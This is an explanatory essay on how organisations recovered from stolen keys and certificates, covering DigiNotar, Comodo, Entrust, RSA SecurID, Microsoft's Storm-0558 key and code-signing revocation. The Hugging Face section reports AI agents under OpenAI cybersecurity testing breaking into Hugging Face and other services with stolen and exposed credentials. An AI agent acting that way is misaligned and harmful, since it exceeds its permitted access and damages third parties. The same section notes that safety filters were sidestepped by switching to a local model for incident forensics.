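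One customer, Alegeus Technologies, which runs payment systems for health benefits, sued DigiCert the next morning. Alegeus told a federal court in Utah that it had to coordinate the change with hundreds of clients, and that its contracts generally entitled them to much more than 24 hours' notice. About an hour later, before DigiCert could respond, the court issued a temporary restraining order that barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates for up to seven days.

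The order covered only Alegeus, but within an hour of receiving it, DigiCert extended the deadline for all its customers from one day after the notice to five, which was 3 August. In DigiCert's incident report to Mozilla, Rowley (2024) attributes that decision to talks with customers and browser makers about the effects on critical infrastructure. DigiCert then tried to work out which customers had exceptional reasons for delay, but the claims came in faster than its staff could review them. It revoked all the website certificates on 3 August, the day the court lifted the order at both companies' request.

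Many customers had lost part of the first day because they didn't see the notice. Some mistook the email for a phishing attempt. Most affected customers replaced certificates by hand, and even some with automated systems couldn't finish within 24 hours. heise reports that a large German telecommunications company ordered extra weekend shifts to replace several thousand certificates before the extended deadline.

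CAs took the court order seriously because other customers could seek similar ones. The CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting in Tokyo, calls such orders "an existential threat". Alegeus had argued that a week's delay would not harm DigiCert, which may well be true, but revocation is supposed to protect a site's visitors, and nobody represented them in court. The slides propose that CAs be required to contest such orders and that the industry prepare a standard response.

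Opinions differed on how much the delay mattered. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), a blog post by Matt Palmer, argues that a company unable to change certificates within hours is "playing chicken" with its security, because someone may one day actually have its key. A reader replied that Alegeus had plainly authorised its own certificates, so revoking them a week late endangered nobody, while revoking them on time would have interrupted health services.

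The reader seems right about the certificates, and Palmer seems right about the company. After a theft, Alegeus's contracts would have required the same notice, and its clients would have had the same work to do. A thief could have used that week to impersonate the sites where people manage their health payments.

DigiCert's deadline also shows that owners can replace certificates quickly when they have to. After Heartbleed, most owners could choose whether to act, and three weeks later about seven in eight of the exposed certificates had still not been revoked. DigiCert's customers knew that their certificates would stop working whatever they did, and DigiCert completed the revocation in five days. However, DigiCert was dealing with far fewer organisations, many of them large companies with enough staff to work through a weekend.

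Both CAs concluded that certificate replacement must be automated. In 2020 Let's Encrypt proposed a way for a CA to notify an owner's server before revoking its certificate, so that the server can fetch a new one without anyone having to read an email. This became ACME Renewal Information. After its own incident, DigiCert promised to support it by December 2024. The notifications don't help owners who still install certificates by hand, as several people objected in the discussion of DigiCert's report. DigiCert expected shorter certificate lifetimes to force these owners to automate. Under the 47-day limit due in 2029, they will have to replace every certificate about eight times a year.

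## What happens when a certificate authority is compromised?

A site's owner can recover from a stolen key because the CA that signed the site's certificate can revoke it. But an intruder who takes control of a CA's signing can create certificates for any site, including sites that have never dealt with that CA. Even if Google replaced all its keys, browsers would still accept a forged certificate for google.com from any CA they trusted. To stop the forgeries from working, someone has to find and revoke every one, or browsers have to stop trusting the CA.

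DigiNotar, a small Dutch CA that had begun as a collaboration between notaries, was compromised in 2011. It sold certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and the Dutch government's systems.

### Forgeries that nobody could list

The Dutch security company Fox-IT investigated the break-in. According to *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the intruder got in on 17 June through web servers with outdated software, reached the CA servers on 1 July, and produced the first forged certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed nine days later, when a routine check that had stopped working resumed and turned up certificates with no matching office records. It revoked the forgeries it knew about, and by the end of July its staff thought they had contained the problem.

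They had missed at least one fraudulent certificate, which covered all of Google's sites under google.com. In August someone used it to intercept connections to Google, almost entirely in Iran. Queries about this certificate reached DigiNotar's OCSP server from 298,140 internet addresses. The attack came to light only at the end of the month, when a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google support forum about a page that Chrome had blocked. Chrome had blocked it because the browser ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites.

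The attackers did not block the revocation queries. DigiNotar's server received more than 650,000 of them and returned "good" every time, because the standard at the time required that response for any serial number a server didn't recognise, and the intruder's certificate was missing from DigiNotar's records. Fox-IT eventually found its serial number in a deleted database file. On 1 September DigiNotar reversed the rule, so that its server returned "revoked" for every number not on a list of known valid certificates.

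Fox-IT found traces of 531 forged certificates in the logs but could recover only 333 of them. For the other 198, the logs contained a name but not the serial number a CA needs to revoke a certificate. Another 236 serial numbers matched no known certificate. The true total is unknowable because the logs were kept on the CA servers, which the intruder fully controlled. Someone had deleted records, and logging was off for some hours.

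Even the list of valid certificates was unreliable. DigiNotar's software may have allowed the intruder to copy the serial number and dates of a genuine certificate and change only the public key. A status check on such a forgery would return "good", because the serial number belonged to a real customer's certificate. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore concluded that nobody could trust any certificate from the affected authorities, including those dated before the break-in.

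The intruder probably never had a copy of the signing keys. DigiNotar kept them in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and is designed not to release the key. Fox-IT found signs that the intruder had tried to use the device directly, but no evidence that a key had left it. This isn't conclusive, because the device lost its logs whenever someone switched it off. An employee had to activate each key with a smartcard, but DigiNotar couldn't show when anyone had done so. Some keys were always active because the servers used them to sign revocation lists automatically. Fox-IT could clear only one authority of misuse, the one for shop payment terminals, because its smartcard had reportedly stayed in a vault.

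Because DigiNotar kept its keys in hardware, the intruder could not forge more certificates after losing access to the company's network. But the certificates already forged were as convincing as if the intruder had stolen the keys.

### Browsers drop DigiNotar

Distrust solves the problem of the missing list. If a browser rejects everything that leads back to DigiNotar, it rejects the unknown forgeries too.

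Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), by Johnathan Nightingale, who ran Firefox engineering, gave three reasons for removing DigiNotar permanently. DigiNotar had known about fraudulent certificates for six weeks, including some for Mozilla's own add-ons site, without telling Mozilla. Nobody knew how many there were. And people were already using them in attacks.

Removal took more than one attempt. Other CAs had signed some of DigiNotar's root keys, just as Let's Encrypt's older root signed its newer one, so a browser could still trust DigiNotar's certificates after its root was deleted. Mozilla (2011) prevented this on 6 September by marking the certificates as explicitly distrusted. According to Microsoft's *More on DigiNotar Certificates, and September Bulletins* (2011), Microsoft removed two roots on 29 August, blocked the rest of DigiNotar's authorities in early September,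 and then blocked six more root certificates that the CAs Entrust and GTE had signed. On Windows XP and Server 2003, that last update included only those six and left out the earlier ones. Route Fifty (2011), a news site for US state and local officials, reported that Microsoft fixed the omission on 19 September, three weeks after the first removal.

At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla's first update exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for government use, which led back to the state's own root. The government's computer emergency team believed that DigiNotar issued these separately and that the intruder hadn't reached them.

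On the afternoon of 2 September, Fox-IT told officials that it couldn't rule this out, because the intruder had administrator rights to the Windows domain that contained all the CA servers. Fox-IT never identified a forged government certificate, but it found two unexplained serial numbers on the server that issued government certificates. The cabinet reversed its position that evening. At a press conference that night, the interior minister withdrew the government's trust in DigiNotar and announced that the state had taken over running its certificate systems. Mozilla then ended the exemption.

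*Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, the Dutch justice inspectorate's review of the emergency response, gives a further reason for the takeover. Other companies also issued certificates under the state's root, and officials feared that browser makers would reject all of them. Giving up DigiNotar quickly was a way to keep browsers trusting the other companies' certificates.

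### The Netherlands asks for more time

DigiNotar had tens of thousands of certificates in use. Many secured automated connections between computers, where nobody was present to read a warning or click past it. On 5 September, two ministers told parliament in the Dutch government's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011) that withdrawing all the certificates at once could seriously disrupt these connections. They wanted to phase out every DigiNotar certificate as soon as possible.

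Microsoft planned to release its full block on Tuesday 6 September. Dutch officials spent much of the weekend asking it to wait. Microsoft hesitated, partly because it didn't want its users to be protected later than its competitors' users, but agreed on Monday morning. Forstrom (2011) confirmed in *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* that the company was delaying the update in the Netherlands for a week "at the explicit request of the Dutch government". Dutch users could still install it manually. Microsoft then backed out of a joint press release because it didn't want a government to appear to be directing its security decisions.

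The delay helped organisations that still needed DigiNotar's certificates, but it left Dutch Windows users less protected than everyone else for a week. This was probably reasonable because the government had seen no sign of anyone using the forgeries in the Netherlands, though it would have been much harder to defend in Iran.

Officials let each organisation arrange its own replacements, because a central scheme would have been slow and would have forced them to decide who went first. The minister had told citizens not to log in to government websites until new certificates were in place, as Computerwoche's *Hackers steal SSL certificates for CIA, MI6, Mossad* reported. By 6 September the government considered DigiD, which citizens use to log in to public services, safe again. Recovery took longer elsewhere. The crisis team decided on 8 September to form seven specialist teams to help struggling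 municipalities, and lawyers still had about 13,000 certificates to replace. The tax authority promised leniency to people who missed deadlines because of the incident.

Once most customers had moved, DigiNotar's remaining certificates could be withdrawn. Its government certificates and its certificates for legal signatures ended on 28 September, and most of the others on 1 November. The tax authority kept using some after that, with extra security measures, and accepted the remaining risk.

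A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, about three weeks after the Gmail user's post. Its American parent company, VASCO, had claimed that the breach would have little material effect on DigiNotar's business, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. But a CA has almost nothing to sell once browsers reject it, and on 14 September the Dutch telecoms regulator had also ended DigiNotar's registration as a provider of legal signatures.

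### Are some authorities too large to remove?

Some people thought DigiNotar's honest customers deserved better. In a comment on Nightingale's post, Ken Dawber complained that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner, and suggested that another competent authority take over DigiNotar's root for a while. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla answered that a new operator couldn't recall forgeries already in circulation. The harm to customers was unfortunate, but leaving the root in place would have endangered far more people, and no CA has a right to be in Firefox.

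Veditz's argument depends on how many customers a CA has, and DigiNotar had relatively few. A forged google.com certificate is just as dangerous from a small CA as from a large one, but removing a CA causes more disruption the more customers it has. If an intruder got the same control over Let's Encrypt, distrusting it would break a large part of the web, and browser makers would be under enormous pressure to find another way.

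Comodo is the usual example of a CA that was too big to remove. On 15 March 2011, an attacker broke into the account of a partner that vetted applicants for Comodo and used it to get nine certificates for sites including Google, Yahoo and Skype. The same attacker may well have breached DigiNotar, because Fox-IT found a phrase in a script on DigiNotar's server that had also appeared after the Comodo breach. Browsers dropped DigiNotar but kept Comodo, a much larger company, and several readers of Mozilla's post asked why.

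I don't think size is needed to explain it.

 

Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) describes a much smaller breach. The attacker never controlled Comodo's own servers or signing keys, so Comodo could list all nine fraudulent certificates. It revoked them as soon as it discovered them and told the browser makers immediately. Comodo knew of only one certificate that the attacker had definitely received, and its server returned "revoked" the first time someone tested it. Browser makers then blocked all nine. A tiny CA with the same breach and the same response would probably have survived too.

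According to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), Comodo issued the certificates directly from a root, with no intermediate authority in between. Browser makers would therefore have had to reject everything under that root, rather than just the affected branch. One reader recalled that Comodo had wrongly issued a certificate for a Mozilla site before and had promised to fix the cause. Another argued that removing a CA that had promptly reported its mistake would only teach other CAs to keep quiet about their own.

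The two companies differed in size, in the extent of the breach and in how they behaved, so comparing them can't show how much size mattered. The delay in the Netherlands is better evidence. DigiNotar was small globally, but it was important enough in the Netherlands that the Dutch government got a security update postponed by a week. If a CA were that important in every country, many governments would probably ask for similar delays.

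### Distrust from a set date

Browser makers have since found a gentler way to remove a CA: rejecting only the certificates it issues after a certain date. Customers can keep their existing certificates until those expire, then buy from another CA. A reader suggested something similar under Mozilla's DigiNotar post, and a developer replied that Mozilla was already considering it. But Veditz pointed out that an intruder who had obtained a certificate with the power to sign others could write any date into a forgery.

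Chrome now avoids this problem by using dates from independent public logs of new certificates. Each log that records a certificate returns a signed timestamp, which accompanies the certificate. A CA can backdate its own certificates but can't forge a log's signature.

Google used this method against Entrust, one of the CAs that had once vouched for DigiNotar's roots, although nobody had stolen Entrust's keys. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), by Google's Chrome team, attributes the decision to six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. The team announced in June that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates after 31 October. According to DigiCert, a competitor that was offering to take over Entrust's customers, the final cut-off dates were 11 November for Chrome, 15 November for Apple and 30 November for Mozilla.

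Entrust's customers had more than four months' warning, while DigiNotar's had days. An Entrust customer could buy a last certificate just before the cut-off and, under the 398-day limit then in force, use it until about the end of 2025. Companies that used Entrust certificates on their internal networks could also set their own copies of Chrome to keep accepting them.

Chrome did the same to two more CAs, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, with a cut-off of 31 July 2025. Some of the affected certificates were issued in the name of Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) says Chrome used a cut-off date to reduce disruption for existing subscribers.

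Google requires a CA to bring Chrome's users more value than risk. This favors large CAs, because a CA's value grows with the number of sites that use it, while even the smallest CA can endanger every site. Rejecting only certificates issued after a set date reduces that advantage by making removal less disruptive, at least when the complaint is poor compliance.

A cut-off date works less well after a break-in. Google had no reason to think that Entrust's existing certificates were forged, so it could safely let them expire. DigiNotar's existing certificates included forgeries, and a cut-off at the end of August would have left every forgery made in July trusted. The public logs would help today, because Chrome rejects new public certificates that have no log timestamps, so an intruder would have to log each forgery to use it against Chrome's users. Investigators could then look for forgeries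 in logs that the intruder didn't control. If they were confident that they had found them all, browser makers could block the forgeries and give honest customers time to move to another authority. Programs that don't check for log timestamps would still accept an unlogged forgery, and the only complete remedy for them is to reject all of the authority's certificates, which is what bankrupted DigiNotar.

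## How are stolen token secrets and cloud signing keys replaced?

DigiNotar's customers depended on browser makers because browsers checked the certificates. With many other secrets, a server run by the issuer or a customer does the checking, so recovery ought to be easier. In three well-documented cases, recovery took from a few days to most of a year.

### RSA ships new tokens

SecurID was a popular login token sold by RSA, the security division of the American technology company EMC. The seed that each token shared with the customer's login server was a 128-bit number, according to Sophos' *RSA compromise*, so nobody could realistically guess it. Most users also had to enter a PIN or password, so finding a lost token wasn't enough to log in.

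A thief with a token's seed could run RSA's algorithm on an ordinary computer and get the same codes as the token, while the owner still had the token and noticed nothing wrong. The algorithm was proprietary, but many of RSA's partners knew it and outsiders had tried to reverse-engineer it, so the system's security depended on the seeds.

On 17 March 2011, RSA announced that an intruder had taken information related to SecurID, but wouldn't specify what. Sophos advised customers to assume the worst, which was that the thief had the seeds and knew which customers they belonged to. Even without a list of customers, a thief who intercepted a few codes might have been able to work out which seed had produced them. If the thief had 40 million seeds and the codes had six digits, about 40 of the seeds would produce any given code at a given moment, and a second code from the same token would almost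 certainly leave only one.

RSA contacted thousands of customers and recommended precautions, but these were mostly ordinary good practice. A customer could have told its server to reject every existing token that same day. Its employees would then have been unable to log in with them, so the customer needed replacements first. And a key fob that only displays numbers can't receive a new seed over the internet. RSA had to manufacture new devices, and its customers had to hand them out and load the matching seeds onto their servers. (SecurID also came as software for computers and phones, which should have been easier to update.)

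RSA didn't offer general replacements until 6 June, 81 days after its announcement. In May, attackers had used the stolen information against the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, acknowledged this in a letter to customers and offered new tokens to companies that used SecurID mainly to protect their networks and intellectual property. He then told the *Wall Street Journal* that RSA would replace tokens for "virtually every customer we have", according to the technology news site eWEEK. About 40 million tokens were in use, and Lockheed planned to replace all of its tokens.

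Bobby Kuzma, who ran a security company in Florida, told eWEEK that RSA had known what was stolen and should have replaced the tokens immediately. Kuzma was moving customers to a competitor's product at the time, but the criticism seems fair because RSA knew more about the theft than its customers did, and only RSA could make the replacements. Even an immediate offer wouldn't have protected everyone quickly, because EMC expected the replacement work it expanded in June to last until about the end of the year.

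The thief doesn't seem to have used the seeds much. In *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee that October, Coviello (2011) said RSA knew of only one attack on another organisation that involved the stolen information, and that the victim had reported it as unsuccessful. Executives at another defence contractor, L-3 Communications, had also blamed copied tokens for an attack there, but RSA hadn't confirmed it.

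### What the $66 million paid for

News reports put the cost of the theft at $66 million. The figure comes from EMC's *Form 10-Q* (2011), its financial report to US regulators for April to June, which records a $66.3 million charge for expanding the programmes that helped customers recover. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the money was for new tokens and monitoring customers' transactions.

The $66.3 million charge may include costs that EMC expected to pay later, although the magazine says EMC had "spent" the money. At the end of June, EMC still had $81.3 million set aside for the recovery. That is more than the whole charge, so some of it must have come from the previous quarter, when EMC booked the cost of investigating the attack, securing its own systems and starting to help customers. The $66.3 million doesn't include those earlier costs.

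EMC set aside more than it needed. EMC's *Form 8-K* (2012) forecasts that releasing the excess would add $18 million to that year's net income. The final cost is uncertain, but it was probably in the tens of millions of dollars. EMC could easily afford this, since it made $546 million in the quarter of the charge. For RSA alone, the charge was heavy, equal to about a third of the division's revenue that quarter.

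Before EMC published its figure, Avivah Litan of the research company Gartner estimated that replacing the tokens would cost RSA about $1.30 each, including shipping and support, or $52 million for all 40 million. Her estimate is reasonably close to EMC's charge, although EMC didn't say how many tokens it expected to replace and was also paying for monitoring.

Neither number includes the work customers did to hand out the new tokens, register them and help employees who couldn't log in. Even five minutes of staff time per employee would probably have cost more than the $1.30 for each token. The customers' total cost may well have been larger than EMC's, but nobody seems to have added it up.

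### One key for every mailbox

The group that stole the SecurID seeds from RSA may also have been involved in a 2023 intrusion, in which a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read senior US officials' email. Google found a link between the two groups, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, considers Storm-0558 to be affiliated with China.

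When someone logs in to an online email service, the provider's identity system checks the password and issues an authentication token. Unlike a SecurID token, this is a piece of data that states who the user is. The identity system signs it with a private key. The mail server verifies the signature with the matching public key and opens the mailbox without asking for the password again. Anyone who has the private key can write a token naming any user and sign it. Storm-0558 did this, so it didn't need its victims' passwords.

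The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook addresses. Microsoft used separate keys for business and government accounts. At customers' request, it provided a single place to look up all its public keys, but it didn't properly update its token-checking software to distinguish the two kinds of key. Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service, therefore accepted tokens signed with a consumer key, so anyone with the stolen key could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox worldwide.

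### Why a key from 2016 still worked

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It postponed the retirement because it was having difficulty making the consumer key system more secure. The system was more than 20 years old, and staff replaced its keys infrequently and by hand. Later in 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to one of these manual replacements, Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys. It had already automated rotation for business accounts and intended to do the same for consumer accounts, but hadn't done so by 2023. It also had no alarm for keys that had become too old.

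By then, Microsoft's systems were no longer supposed to sign new tokens with the 2016 key, but its services still accepted tokens signed with it. Many site owners made a similar mistake after Heartbleed, when they installed new certificates but never had the old ones revoked.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued manual rotation, finished automating it or set up alerts for old keys. It recommends frequent, automated rotation, for example monthly. The decision to stop rotating keys is still understandable, because a failed rotation locks out customers the same day, while an old key causes no visible trouble unless someone has stolen it.

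If Storm-0558 stole the key years before using it, as Microsoft suspects, monthly rotation would have made the key useless by then. Rotation would have helped less against a newly stolen key. Storm-0558's known access lasted about 40 days, so a thief with a fresh key could have done most of the same spying before the next rotation.

The Board also recommends keeping a record of every token the identity system issues and checking each incoming token against it. A forged token would then fail even if its signature were valid, because the record would have no entry for it. DigiNotar made a similar change when it set its server to reject any certificate missing from its list of valid ones. After Chinese hackers broke into its network in 2009, Google redesigned its identity system around such records as far as it could. But the method can't protect other companies' services that rely on a cloud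 provider's logins.

### Eight days or eleven

The US State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023, a month after the first known break-in to a mailbox. Its security team had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual access to email. The alert depended on detailed logs that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium licence, and few other victims had those logs.

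The department contacted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft at first assumed that the attackers had compromised the users' devices or stolen their credentials, which is much more common than forging tokens. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices because of that theory, but the devices were not involved in the attack.

It isn't clear exactly when Microsoft stopped the forgeries. The Cyber Safety Review Board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June but didn't discover until 26 June that Storm-0558 was using it to sign tokens. The Board doesn't explain this order of events. By 27 June, Microsoft had also cleared data stored in other systems that might have caused them to keep accepting credentials derived from the key. The recovery therefore took eight to eleven days from the State Department's report, and Microsoft spent most of that time finding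 the cause.

After Microsoft acted, Storm-0558 tried and failed to make more tokens with the old key. Microsoft almost immediately saw the group sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes, which is good evidence that the forged tokens no longer worked. Because Microsoft's systems weren't signing anything with the old key, any token with its signature had to be a forgery, and investigators could use the logs to see which accounts the group had targeted.

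By 3 July, Microsoft had also fixed the flaw that let consumer keys open business mailboxes and replaced its other signing keys, issuing the new ones from a system it considered safer. It still didn't know how Storm-0558 had obtained the old key. It investigated 46 theories, and in September 2023 it published the one it considered most probable, that the key had ended up in a file saved when a computer crashed. Microsoft never found a file containing the key, and took six months to correct the post. Without knowing how the old key was stolen, it couldn't be sure that the new ones were safe from the same method.

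Storm-0558 had broken into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and replacing the key could not get them back.

Microsoft could replace the key without its customers' help, but it still had to tell them about the break-in. Some thought the notices were spam, much as DigiCert's customers later mistook a real warning for phishing. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email telling him to change his password looked suspicious, so he changed the password without using the link. He learned what had happened when the FBI contacted him a month later. The FBI eventually notified every account owner it had identified.

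### Hugging Face changes its secrets

The third recovery began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI dates the main compromise to 11–13 July in its technical report on the incident. The agents obtained several kinds of credentials, including ones for Hugging Face's cloud services and for the clusters of computers that run its website. They had also found Hugging Face users' access tokens that were already exposed on the internet.

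These credentials had different uses, but Hugging Face could rotate most of them in the same way. It first had to find out which ones the agents had reached. Its logs contained more than 17,000 events, so it used AI to reconstruct the attack and list the affected credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this took hours rather than the usual days.

The company had tried commercial AI models first, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. Running the model locally also meant that Hugging Face didn't have to send the stolen credentials to another company while trying to replace them.

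By 16 July, Hugging Face had revoked and replaced the credentials it knew were affected. It had also rebuilt the compromised machines, since an intruder who still controlled one could have copied the new secrets. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised its users to replace their access tokens. At that point it was still checking whether the agents had read any customer or partner data.

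When Hugging Face did all this, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents they were. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the disclosure on 16 July by asking Hugging Face whether it had been affected. Three days later, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network and started revoking credentials there. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) also reports that OpenAI made the connection only through this exchange.

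In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services that Hugging Face didn't run. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could cancel credentials for those services, so OpenAI was notifying the services' owners.

### Who did the work and who paid

| Recovery | Who had to act | How long it took | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
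| SecurID seeds | RSA and every customer that replaced its tokens | 81 days until the general offer, then about seven months of expected work | EMC, with a $66.3 million charge in one quarter, and customers for their own labour |
| Microsoft signing key | Microsoft | 8–11 days from the first report to the end of the forgeries | Microsoft for the repair, and the victims for their own investigations |
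| Hugging Face credentials | Hugging Face, OpenAI for its own systems, and the owners of other exposed accounts | At most five days from the start of the main compromise for the credentials known to be affected, longer for the rest | Mainly Hugging Face for its own repair and OpenAI for its own |

Microsoft replaced its key much faster than RSA replaced its tokens, even though Microsoft has more than a billion customers, far more than RSA had. The number of people who depend on a secret seems to matter less than the number of places where someone has to change it. Microsoft could withdraw its key through systems it ran itself. The SecurID seeds were in some 40 million devices and on customers' own servers, so RSA needed the customer to change both the device and the seed on the server for every token it replaced.

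The times aren't directly comparable, because they start from different events. RSA knew about its theft in March and chose to wait before making a general offer of replacement tokens. Neither Microsoft nor its customers noticed the intruders for a month, and Microsoft then spent most of its eight to eleven days looking for the cause. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems within days and could tell from its logs which credentials to replace.

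The costs are even harder to compare because I found no published total for Microsoft or Hugging Face, and people outside both companies also had expenses. The US Commerce Department, for example, collected every affected device and temporarily stopped using the affected mailboxes. OpenAI slowed some of its research while it tightened security.

Hugging Face also left some of the work to its users, advising them to replace their access tokens. It could presumably have cancelled every token itself, since its own servers check them, but any program that used one would have stopped working until its owner installed a replacement. Leaving the choice to users avoided that disruption but relied on them to act on a precautionary warning, and most site owners had been slow to replace their certificates after Heartbleed.

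## What can revocation and rotation not undo?

Microsoft shut Storm-0558 out by withdrawing one key, but the group kept the emails it had already downloaded. Most recoveries leave the thief with something, and how much depends on what the key was for and whether anyone can still change what it opens.

### Recordings made before the theft

Replacing a stolen key does not protect traffic that the thief has already recorded and can decrypt with that key. The protection has to be in place before the theft. Current TLS provides this protection, called forward secrecy, by using a new temporary key for each connection. The two ends never send this key. They usually agree on it through Diffie–Hellman key exchange.

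The browser and server share two public numbers, a prime p and a base g. The browser picks a secret random number a, divides g^a by p and sends the remainder. The server does the same with a secret b, and signs the exchange with its long-term private key. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and again takes the remainder. Both get the remainder of g^(ab) divided by p, and derive the encryption key from it.

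With p = 23 and g = 5, for example, a browser whose secret is 6 sends 8, and a server whose secret is 15 sends 19. The browser computes 19^6, the server computes 8^15, and both get a remainder of 2 after dividing by 23. Someone listening sees 23, 5, 8 and 19, and with numbers this small could find the secrets by trying every possibility. Real exchanges use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent calculation on elliptic curves, and no ordinary computer could finish the search.

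When the connection ends, both sides delete their secrets, so a later thief finds nothing that would decrypt a recording. But some servers keep data that lets returning visitors reconnect faster, and anyone who steals it may be able to decrypt recorded sessions. A large quantum computer could also work out the secrets from a recording, so browsers and servers have begun adding methods designed to resist such attacks. Forward secrecy doesn't suit stored files, because their owner has to keep the key to read them.

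Mobile phone networks had a similar weakness. The factory writes a secret key into each SIM card, and the phone company keeps a copy. The phone and the network compute the encryption key for a call from that secret key and a random number, which the network sends unencrypted. Anyone who has the secret key and a recording of the call can usually compute the same encryption key.

In February 2015 the news site The Intercept reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that British and American intelligence agencies had stolen SIM keys in bulk from Gemalto, a leading SIM card manufacturer. Gemalto replied that the agencies had probably attacked it in 2010 and 2011 but had reached only its office networks and couldn't have taken keys on a large scale. If the agencies did take keys, the phone companies' remedy would have been a new card for every affected customer, similar to RSA's remedy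 for SecurID. New cards would have protected later calls, but the agencies could still have decrypted any calls they had already recorded.

### Signatures that outlive a certificate

A website's key signs something new for every connection, so an old signature is useless to a thief. But a developer signs a program once, and people may install it years later, after the certificate has expired. To avoid signing everything again, Windows developers can get a timestamp from an independent service, which certifies when they signed the program. Windows then keeps accepting the program after the certificate expires.

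Someone with a stolen key can get a timestamp for malware in the same way. When a CA revokes a code-signing certificate, it chooses the date from which the revocation applies, and Windows still accepts programs timestamped before that date. Kotzias, Matic and colleagues found that timestamped malware could pass Windows' checks even after the CA had revoked the certificate.

Suppose a software company gets its certificate in January. A thief copies the key in March and signs malware in April, and the company finds out in June. The CA has several options:

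- It can date the revocation to January, when it issued the certificate. This is a "hard" revocation. The malware's signature stops working, but so does the signature on every program the company has signed with that key, and customers need new copies.
- It can choose a date in March, just before the theft. All the malware fails and the company's earlier programs keep working. This is the best outcome, but somebody has to know when the theft happened.
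- It can choose May, because the earliest malware that anyone has found is from May. The April malware then stays valid, possibly forever.

The last two are "soft" revocations. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) measured how CAs chose between these options and how often they got the date wrong. Researchers can collect website certificates by scanning the internet, but code-signing certificates come attached to programs, so the team extracted 145,582 of them from about 965,000 signed files. The files came from earlier studies, the antivirus company Symantec and VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files with dozens of antivirus programs. The team also downloaded the CAs' revocation lists every day between April and September 2017. A list gives the date from which each revocation applies, but not the day the CA added it.

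CAs had revoked 5,410 of the certificates, and 83% of these revocations were soft. In 132 cases, the CA had set a revocation date later than the certificate's expiry date. Such a revocation has no effect on properly timestamped programs, because the developer or thief must have signed them before the certificate expired.

To find malware that had survived a revocation, Kim and colleagues needed signing dates, which they had for files from 1,022 revoked certificates. Of these certificates, 891 had soft revocations. In 45 cases the CA set the revocation date too late, and 250 malicious files remained valid, about 5% of the malware they examined. Their summary table lists 62 certificates and 402 files without explaining the difference. Both counts are probably too low, because the team could check only the files in its own data. In the worst case, the revocation date was 1,019 days after the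 certificate was first used to sign malware.

Slow revocation probably did more harm. For the 254 certificates where the team could compare the dates, the CA published the revocation an average of 171 days after signed malware was first detected. A few very slow cases raised that average, but the median was still 38 days, and the industry's rules allowed seven. A CA that eventually picks the right revocation date makes all the malware invalid, but that doesn't help people who installed it in the meantime.

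CAs also didn't know about many of the certificates used for malware. To estimate the total, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to count wild animals. If Symantec had seen n₁ of these certificates, VirusTotal had seen n₂, and p appeared in both sets, then the total is about n₁ × n₂ / p. For example, with 100 in each set and 20 in both, the estimate would be 500.

They estimated that between 1,004 and 1,786 certificates used for malware were still unrevoked, depending on the week. This was 2.74 times as many as Symantec and VirusTotal had seen between them. The method assumes that the two sets are independent, but security companies share samples. Sharing makes the overlap larger and the estimate smaller, so the researchers treat their result as a minimum.

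Even a prompt revocation with the right date may not reach the user's computer. Kim and colleagues found that revocation checks for signed software often failed without any attacker, although Adam Langley had expected soft-fail checks to work fairly well there. They found 788 certificates with no address for checking revocation and 13 revocation lists that were never available, including one whose domain name was up for sale. Windows ran the affected programs with its normal prompt for trusted software.

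Some CAs made the problem worse by removing 278 revoked certificates from their revocation lists, at least some of them because the certificates had expired. The signature on a timestamped program can remain valid after the certificate expires, so the CA has to keep the revocation on its list indefinitely. For website certificates, removal after expiry is harmless because browsers reject expired certificates anyway.

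Kim and colleagues propose a public log in which developers record every program they sign. A company could then look for the first entry it didn't recognise and give the CA an accurate date. A thief wouldn't record a program voluntarily, though, so the log would help only if Windows blocked programs missing from it.

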